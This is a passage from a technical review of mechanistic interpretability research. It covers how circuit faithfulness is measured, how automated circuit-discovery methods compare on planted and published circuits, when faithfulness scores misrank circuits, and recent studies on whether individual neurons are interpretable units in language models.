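They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. If D is the average difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's, the share of the head's effect that the account explains is

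1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(the head's direct effect removed) = 76.9%.

This evidence is stronger than a test on the original sentences would have been, because it covers text unrelated to the task. Almost a quarter of the effect is still unexplained, though, and McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly. They also did not establish why such heads form. Removing the head's direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the original guess about hedging but doesn't prove it.

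Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair. When the name movers are removed, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the negative heads stop pushing its score down. The two negative heads produced 39% of the self-repair in this task. Backup heads do the opposite, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the copying stops. It is still unclear what the backup heads detect. Deleting the part of the name movers' signal that directly encodes the right name made little difference to most backup heads.

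### How the test affects the verdict

By 2024, researchers had begun to examine the tests themselves. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that anyone measuring faithfulness has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them
- what replacement value to use
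- which token positions to change
- whether to remove a signal or restore it
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. In their own experiments, apparently minor changes often produced very different scores.

Two of these choices affect what the 87% score means. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by keeping or ablating whole heads, and keeping a head keeps all its connections, including those the circuit leaves out. The replacement value, an average over three-name sentences, still carries the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. The 87% therefore measures only the choice between two names. Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

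Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how published circuits compare with an ideal one. They designed three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
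- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into networks by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | fail | fail | fail |
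| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

Two of the name circuit's three failures are less damaging than they look. A circuit whose logit difference was 3.5 whenever the model's was 3.56 would fail the equivalence test, because its score would always be slightly lower. The minimality test removes one connection at a time and keeps the rest of the circuit, so we should expect it to reject connections to backup heads, which matter mainly when the name movers are removed. Shi and colleagues also found that the published circuits were far from random selections of parts. The failure of independence is harder to dismiss, because it means that something outside the 26 heads still carries information relevant to the task. This agrees with the large gaps that Wang and colleagues had found in their own completeness test.

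### Different circuits from different words

If a circuit depends on the test, it may also depend on the inputs used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, examined this with two simpler tasks. In the main one, literal sequence copying, a model receives a series of unrelated words followed by the start of the same series. It has to predict the word that came next the first time. In the other, subject–verb agreement, the model chooses between "is" and "are" when a noun between the subject and verb differs from the subject in number.

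The researchers varied only how common the words in each task were. For the copying task, they used four groups of words, from rare to very common, and a fifth set drawn from all four. An automated search then removed connections that made little difference to the output. They ran this search three times for each of five Pythia models on each set of words, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits for the same task often had less than half their connections in common. In the table below, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number found in either circuit. For connections that the search found for only one set of words, the last column compares how much they improved accuracy on the other sets with how much they improved it on that set.

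| Model size (parameters) | Overlap, same set of words | Overlap, different sets | Benefit carried over to other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The differences between the lists of connections are not enough to show that the models process rare and common words differently. Connections that seemed specific to one set of words helped almost as much with the others, and much of the variation also appeared when the researchers repeated the search with the same set. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections turned up in all three searches, yet the resulting circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data.

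In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. This shared core included many previous-token and induction heads, as the standard account of copying predicts. The researchers also swapped activations between sentences with rare words and sentences with common ones. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time.

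These tests might have missed a real difference, so the researchers built a case where they knew one existed. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

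The study also measured the effect of testing whole components instead of connections, the mismatch that Miller and colleagues had noticed in the name circuit. For this comparison, the shared core contained only connections found for all five sets. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in that core raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, so testing whole components can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

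The agreement task gave a similar result, with 94% to 99% of the benefit carrying over, although the researchers did not repeat the swaps there. They claim a single mechanism, but they did not test whether the same components work at different token positions or carry different information for rare and common words. They also could not tell whether the models contain several independent routes to the answer or the search chooses arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. *Explanation Multiplicity* had found alternative circuits that were not interchangeable, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

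### What has lasted

The central part of the name circuit has changed least. Name movers copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer their attention away from the repeated name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) starts from this account, but that is weak evidence because the study did not derive it again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites better support from Tigges and colleagues, who in 2024 found consistent circuits for the task in Pythia models of different sizes. The algorithm also stayed stable during training while individual components changed. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the published circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts, even though worse circuits often scored higher under mean ablation.

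Later work kept this core and added to it. It found that self-repair is a general feature of language models, including those trained without dropout, and that the negative heads also suppress copying outside this task.

The exact list of parts has been less stable. An earlier abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* listed 28 heads instead of 26, and Wang and colleagues said their cutoff for the eight backup heads was arbitrary. The list may also depend on the sentences. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families that matched different sentence templates. The same name mover could keep its role in several families while carrying different internal signals. Changing the template, unlike replacing rare words with common ones, alters the order of the names, so the families may reflect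 real differences in how the model finds the answer.

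## Networks whose circuit is known in advance

When two groups find different circuits in GPT-2 Small, they can compare scores, but they have no independent record of how the model works. Some researchers therefore start with a system they already understand, apply the usual methods to it, and check whether they find its known mechanism.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to whole instructions. In a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, Jonas and Kording removed one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped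 all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

Transistors needed only for Donkey Kong do small general jobs, such as helping to add two bits, which one game happens to need and another does not. They can therefore be mistaken for parts of a Donkey Kong circuit. Measuring activity was also misleading, because some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel although they had no direct role in setting it.

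Jonas and Kording tested the methods but not the whole cycle, because they did not use the results of one experiment to design the next. But they doubted that the cycle would always succeed. They wrote that guessing and falsifying may eventually produce the right model if the brain is simple, but that otherwise the approach "may not ever converge". They also thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

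### Planting a circuit in a transformer

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's circuit is known from the program. One such program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks so far. For the input "x a x x", the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

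Most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, which makes them look very different from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out the compiled circuits. They started from an existing method that swaps a value in the compiled circuit, makes the matching swap in the new network, and trains the new network to give the same output as the circuit.

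With that method, a network can pass every test on the planted circuit even though other components also affect its output. Suppose a network computes 3x + 2 by adding three components, a = 3x + 2, b = x and c = −x, and only a belongs to the planted circuit. Because b and c cancel, copying a from one run into another always gives the output the circuit predicts. For example, copying a from an input of 4 into a run on 1 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14. But copying b instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should have stayed at 5.

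Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping components outside the circuit and penalising any change in the output. At first they swapped these components one at a time, which could miss components that back each other up. For example, if a network computes y = max(a, b) and a equals b, lowering only one of them doesn't change y. For later networks they swapped a random half of the outside components together.

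Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified name-completion circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, have since used 84 of the circuits to test AI agents. In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, every swap in the validation data had the intended effect.

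Even a planted circuit can score poorly on a faithfulness test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Replacing any one outside component with its average had almost no effect, but replacing them all at once can push the remaining activations outside their normal range. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is wrong. Zero ablation made some outside components look important even when they were ablated one at a time. Gupta and colleagues thought this might mean that the planted circuits are not entirely accurate, but noted that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

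### Four ways to search for a circuit

Researchers have automated the search for circuits in several ways. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) tests connections directly:

1. Start with the whole network and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace the signal on one connection with its value from another input.
3. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, leave that connection out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
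4. Repeat with the next connection until none is left to test.

The circuit ACDC reports can depend on the order in which it tests units, because each decision to remove or keep a unit depends on the earlier ones. In the network y = max(a, b), for example, ACDC can remove whichever unit it tests first, but must then keep the other.

Testing every connection takes a long time in a large network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a signal changes. If a signal has the value z in the original run and z′ in the other run, and m is the measure of performance, the connection's score is

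(z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z.

EAP then keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. The estimate fails when the output does not change at a steady rate as the signal changes. Suppose m = min(z, 1), z = 3 and z′ = 0. Replacing z with z′ lowers m from 1 to 0, so the connection matters. But m is flat around z = 3, so the gradient and EAP's score are both 0.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. In this example, the gradient is 1 from 0 to 1, and 0 from 1 to 3, so it averages 1/3. The score becomes −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is the true change.

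Edgewise subnetwork probing (Edge-SP) learns which connections to keep. It gives each connection a number between 0 (replace the signal) and 1 (keep it), and leaves the network's weights fixed. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

(difference from the full network's output) + λ · (sum of the numbers).

A larger λ produces a smaller circuit.

### How well the searches recover planted circuits

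In a network with a planted circuit, researchers can check whether a method ranks the planted connections above the rest. The usual measure is the chance that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gupta and colleagues calculated this score for each method on 16 networks. The table shows the chance that a random one of ACDC's 16 scores is higher than a random one of the other method's. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

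| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | yes |
| Subnetwork probing of whole components | 74% | yes |
| Edge-SP | 54% | yes |
| EAP-IG | 56% | no |

An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits that researchers had identified by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but tests on the planted circuits did. Gupta and colleagues also concluded that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but failing to find a difference across 16 networks does not establish that. EAP may have done poorly partly because their training method gave the networks unusually small gradients.

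Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a wider benchmark, with four pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters and one network with a planted name-completion circuit. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in the pretrained models, so there the benchmark measures faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full network) − m(everything ablated)),

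where m is a logit difference. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One metric averages f and rewards circuits that perform well. The other averages |1 − f| and rewards circuits that behave like the full network. A circuit with f = 1.2 outperforms the network, which helps on the first metric and hurts on the second.

The best results came from methods that estimate each connection's effect, such as EAP, and methods that learn which connections to keep, such as Edge-SP. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. For the pretrained models, these are gains in faithfulness and do not show that the methods found more of the right connections.

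The benchmark also compares ways of locating an algorithm's variables in a network. DAS did best at first, and methods with non-linear parts improved results substantially in the competition. Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, so those gains need careful checking.

### When a better search picks a worse circuit

Many searches try to maximise faithfulness, and researchers also use it to choose among the circuits they find. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether choosing the more faithful of two circuits of the same size gives the better one. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which circuits in pretrained language models had already been published: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and predicting the letters of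 an acronym (Acronym).

They gave each circuit S two scores. The faithfulness score F compares probabilities on 100 validation prompts. If the intact model gives an answer y the probability p(y), and the circuit gives it q(y) while everything outside the circuit is ablated, then

F(S) = −average of Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches score below 0. The held-out behaviour score Q is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even if that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that name a later year. F can use resampled values, averages or zeros as replacements, but Q always uses resampled values, with three different replacement prompts for each test prompt.

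A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher Q has the lower F. One misranked pair in the name-completion task consisted of the published circuit and a circuit that EAP-IG had found:

| | Published circuit | EAP-IG's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 963 | 963 |
| Answers that match the intact model's (Q) | 99% | 96% |
| Higher faithfulness (F) | no | yes |

A more thorough search finds both circuits, compares their faithfulness and keeps the worse one, whereas a search that missed the second circuit would have kept the published one. Repeating the comparison in the same way would not correct the mistake.

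F's ranking can be reasonable even when it counts as a misranking. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 on each of ten prompts. Circuit A gives that answer 0.6 every time, so all its answers match the model's, but its F is −0.226. Circuit B gives it 0.9 on nine prompts and 0.4 on the tenth, so only 90% of its answers match, but its F is −0.055. F ranks B higher, which is reasonable because B reproduces the model's probabilities exactly on nine of the ten prompts.

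Geng and colleagues emphasise a different cause, which they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the signals that reach the parts inside it, so they no longer work under their usual conditions. A small network shows how this can reverse a ranking. It answers "yes" if x + s is greater than 5. The signal s is always 6, while x is 0 on three prompts out of four and −3 on the fourth. The network therefore says "yes" on the first three prompts and "no" on the last. One circuit keeps only x, which carries all the information about the prompt, and the other keeps only s. Their answers match the network's this often:

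| Replacement for the missing signal | Circuit with x | Circuit with s |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a random prompt | 100% | 62.5% |
| Zero | 25% | 75% |

The first circuit always outputs "no" when s is set to zero, and the second always outputs "yes", the more common answer, when x is set to zero. Zero ablation therefore ranks the circuit that ignores the prompt above the one that responds to it.

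### How often misranking happens

To separate the score from the search, Geng and colleagues first made circuits without any search. They took each published or planted circuit and replaced between one component and 75% of its components with others from outside it, keeping the size fixed. They then compared the edited circuits with one another. These are the shares of pairs that F misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks:

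| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than with zeros, F did slightly worse than chance at ranking pairs of circuits. In the pairs it misranked, the circuit with the higher F had a Q that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

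The planted circuits allow a more direct check. The ten InterpBench tasks gave 1,769 comparisons between a planted circuit and an edited version of it. With resampling, F misranked 50 pairs, all with a gap in Q of less than five points. With zero ablation, it misranked 539, and in 364 of those the planted circuit was better by at least five points on Q. Resampling was clearly safer for recognising a known circuit.

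Geng and colleagues then ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP 30 times on each task and compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found. On the pretrained-model tasks, the misranking rates were higher:

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Average gap in Q under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
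| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Under resampling, most of these misranked pairs differed only slightly. The median gap was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 pairs differed by five points or more. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, a gap of 0.67 points usually means two answers out of 300, so many of these pairs might be ordered differently on another set of prompts. The larger losses in the experiments with edited circuits are harder to attribute to chance.

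Changing the formula for F did not solve the problem. Across the four methods, the original score misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, compared with 16.4% for a score based on logit differences and 17.6% for one based on probability differences. Sometimes all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher, so their agreement did not guarantee a correct ranking.

### Restoring the missing signals

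If context distortion causes misranking, undoing part of the distortion should correct the ranking. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of circuits that differed in Q by at least half a point and that F misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They replaced some of the ablated signals with signals recorded in the intact model, without changing either circuit. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals and counted a set as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts.

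They succeeded in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring signals to about 5% of the components that had received ablated ones was enough, and this often meant a single component. A few missing inputs can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful.

This is good evidence that the replaced signals influence the ranking, but it does not mean that context distortion caused 96% of all misrankings. The pairs were specially selected, and with so many attempts, some sets of signals might reverse a ranking whatever caused it. In the network with x and s, restoring s after zero ablation corrects the ranking, but restoring x instead gives the circuit with s a perfect score and leaves the ranking wrong. A useful control would restore signals in correctly ranked pairs and count how often that makes the ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues did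 not run matched random controls. They do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals may supply information that a circuit could not compute itself.

### Limits of the held-out score and of planted circuits

The held-out score, Q, also depends on resampling, so context distortion can affect it too, and it is not an independent measure of the true mechanism. It tests behaviour, which a circuit may reproduce by a different route from the network's. On an InterpBench task that reverses a sequence, the planted circuit matched the network's answers 97.8% of the time, while the circuits that EAP-IG found averaged 100%. Ranking by Q would therefore put the planted circuit below them, even though it is the correct one.

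The way Geng and colleagues tested the planted circuit may help explain this result. To run it, they had to keep every outgoing connection of its components, which increased its size from 14 connections to 177. Another circuit with 177 connections might include all the essential ones and have more useful extra connections. We can't tell from Q whether EAP-IG's circuits did this or produced the same answers in a different way.

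Planted circuits may also differ from those that networks learn on their own. The InterpBench networks are very small, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That claim is too strong if a method such as EAP fails because of the networks' unusually small gradients, which ordinary models may not have. Success on planted circuits may not predict success on ordinary models either. InterpBench's training discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output, whereas in GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published name circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

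## Twelve neurons that change a language model's answer

Researchers studying large pretrained models often show that removing a chosen group of neurons changes the model's answer, which is a simpler result than a full circuit. In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported an example in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The model answered a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

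The comparison shows that these 18 neurons matter more than typical ones. It doesn't show whether all 18 were needed, whether other neurons would have worked as well, or whether the group affects other questions. Ömer Tekin Yavuz examined similar groups in smaller models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, published in November 2026. Each group had 12 neurons, so it had 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all, as Méloux and colleagues had done with every circuit in their toy networks.

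### A group that passes the usual checks

Yavuz measured the margin, the logit difference between the right answer and one chosen alternative. If the margin is m₀ in the intact model and m(S) after an intervention on a set of neurons S, the relative effect is

(m₀ − m(S)) / m₀.

An effect of 0.27 means that the margin fell by 27%, and an effect above 1 means that the model prefers the alternative. Each group consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the six that ranked next by a gradient-based estimate, so that it could include neurons that do little by themselves. All interventions were at the last token of the prompt.

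The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing several neurons together was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects. Zeroing the 12 neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten questions that had not been used to select them.

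These results suggest that the neurons help the model recall capitals, but the neurons did nearly the same thing on every capital question. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. Their activations typically had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on a question about France and 2.6 on one about Sweden, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the margin. Zeroing the neuron on the French question lowers the margin by 1, while copying in the Swedish value raises it by only 0.04. The model relies on this signal, which carries almost no information about France.

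A random-neuron control can't detect this, because the chosen neurons really do matter more than random ones, most of which have little effect. Additivity and transfer don't help either, since removing a constant signal that the model always depends on will do similar damage on every question. A content-matched control exposed the problem. This is a form of resample ablation that takes the replacement values from other inputs of the same kind.

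The result doesn't show what the constant signal is for. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options, so it can't simply be adding to the score of one letter. It might help the model handle multiple-choice questions, or questions about capitals. Replacing its value with one from another capital question would not reveal either role, so what the control can find depends on which inputs are matched.

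### From "Scar" to "Simba"

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 chains of two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, a model has to identify first Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge, and then Scar. In another chain, the Eiffel Tower leads to France and then to Paris. Three small models knew almost all the separate facts but could combine them in only 11 or 12 of the 20 chains. They often answered with the bridge, the same mistake that Goodfire's intervention produced.

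Yavuz kept the chains that each model solved by a large enough margin and selected 12 neurons for each. Yavuz then patched those neurons, copying their activations from the first question in the chain ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the combined question.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the bridge after patching | 10 of 11 chains | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
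| Its written answer begins with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Model prefers the bridge after patching 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Typical relative effect on the margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Typical relative effect of the same neurons on other chains | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The written answers were not always wrong. When asked for the country of the city where the Beatles were formed, the patched Qwen model wrote "Liverpool, England", which begins with the bridge but still contains the right answer.

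Patching raised the logit of the bridge (such as "Simba") by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the answer (such as "Scar") by a median of 3.7, which suggests that the neurons carry some information about the bridge. But when Yavuz copied in activations from the combined question of a different chain, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%, roughly half the effect of the matching patch. A good part of the change therefore comes from disrupting the original answer. A sharper test would be to copy activations from the first Eiffel Tower question into the Lion King question and check whether the model outputs "France".

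### How many neurons the change needs

Few chains needed all 12 neurons. Four were enough to change the Lion King answer in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across the three models, Yavuz changed the answer in 28 chains by patching all 12 neurons, and in eight of those, patching a single neuron was enough.

Often, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Such pairs existed in 3 of the 10 chains that changed in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Yavuz identified these pairs from the margin and did not check the text they produced. Yavuz did check the text for four small subsets in Qwen's Lion King chain. All four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons.

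These neurons seem to make separate contributions to a running total, and the answer changes once enough of them have been altered. Adding up the effects of single neurons and rescaling the total explained 84% to 90% of the variance among subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. Backup components would have produced strong interactions. The subsets therefore don't appear to be separate mechanisms, unlike the two units in y = max(a, b).

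Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin starts at 5, any six neurons will change the answer, so the 12 can be split into two halves that each change it. If the margin starts at 7, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so whether the explanation counts as unique depends only on the starting margin.

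This may explain the link Yavuz found between uniqueness and confidence. Among the chains that changed, 13 of the 15 with an original margin below 4 had disjoint subsets, compared with only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because the cutoff of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results, and because the chains with different margins also involved different questions. If effects add up, two disjoint subsets can each succeed only when their combined effect is more than twice the margin. Qwen had the largest margins, the smallest typical effect relative to them and the fewest disjoint subsets, as additive effects would predict.

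The groups worked on rephrased versions of their own question, and the subsets kept almost the same ranking. On other chains, the groups had little effect, even when Yavuz patched in activations from those chains' own first questions. Twelve neurons might therefore help explain how a model answers one question about *The Lion King*, but not how it combines two facts in general.

The search could also miss neurons that matter only in combination, because it covered just 12 candidates per chain, chosen largely for their individual effects. It also left out everything that happens before the last token. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and the results don't refute that demonstration. But they give good reason to report a content-matched control, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the original margin alongside any such group.

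### Consistent components and specific neurons

A broader study from May 2026 found something similar, so weak transfer may not be peculiar to two-step questions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, name completion and school science questions. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single neurons.

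For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. They called circuits consistent if most of an example's important units also belonged to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zeroed each circuit and calculated

(drop in accuracy on its own task's questions) − (average drop on those questions from zeroing the other tasks' circuits).

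They estimated importance with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

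With heads and blocks, nearly the same components mattered for every example of a task, but they also mattered for other tasks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks. Removing a block disables thousands of neurons at once, so we would expect unrelated tasks to suffer.

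Most of an example's important neurons, by contrast, did not recur. The 10% cutoff probably exaggerates this inconsistency, because in a model with 229,376 neurons it selects about 23,000 per example, and many of those may hardly matter. But neurons remained much less consistent than components at every cutoff Li and Subramani tried, including 1%. Removing the few neurons that did recur usually hurt performance on their own task much more than on others, although removing those found for name completion left accuracy on that task unchanged.

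The search method affected which components were found more than the task did. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone who repeated the search with EAP-IG would get a stable list of components and might mistake it for the task's mechanism, even though much of that stability came from the method and from components needed for every task.

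### Why researchers have returned to neurons

Many researchers had stopped using neurons as units of analysis because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express the original network's activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at a time. Any explanation that uses these features depends partly on how well the autoencoder represents the original network.

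In late 2026, several groups argued for going back to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October essay from Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. On this view, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing is ordinary generalisation. For example, one neuron came to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

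In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to that essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. These tests are better evidence than a plausible label because they check the description's predictions. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

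In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron makes the same contribution on two unrelated topics. It raises the score of "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that we should expect fairly clean neurons, because compression everywhere would create too much interference and the residual stream needs compression more than the MLP neurons do.

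Readable neurons would remove one source of disagreement, because two groups studying the same model start with the same neurons, while two autoencoders may produce different features. Autoencoder features have also not yet shown a clear advantage on the other measures. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of these features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

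But even when we know what each neuron does, we may not know which neurons produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons need no more units than circuits made of autoencoder features, and that small sets of neurons could steer a model's answers about cities and state capitals. A set that is small relative to the model can still contain many neurons, though. Tigges and colleagues had zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest,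 the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

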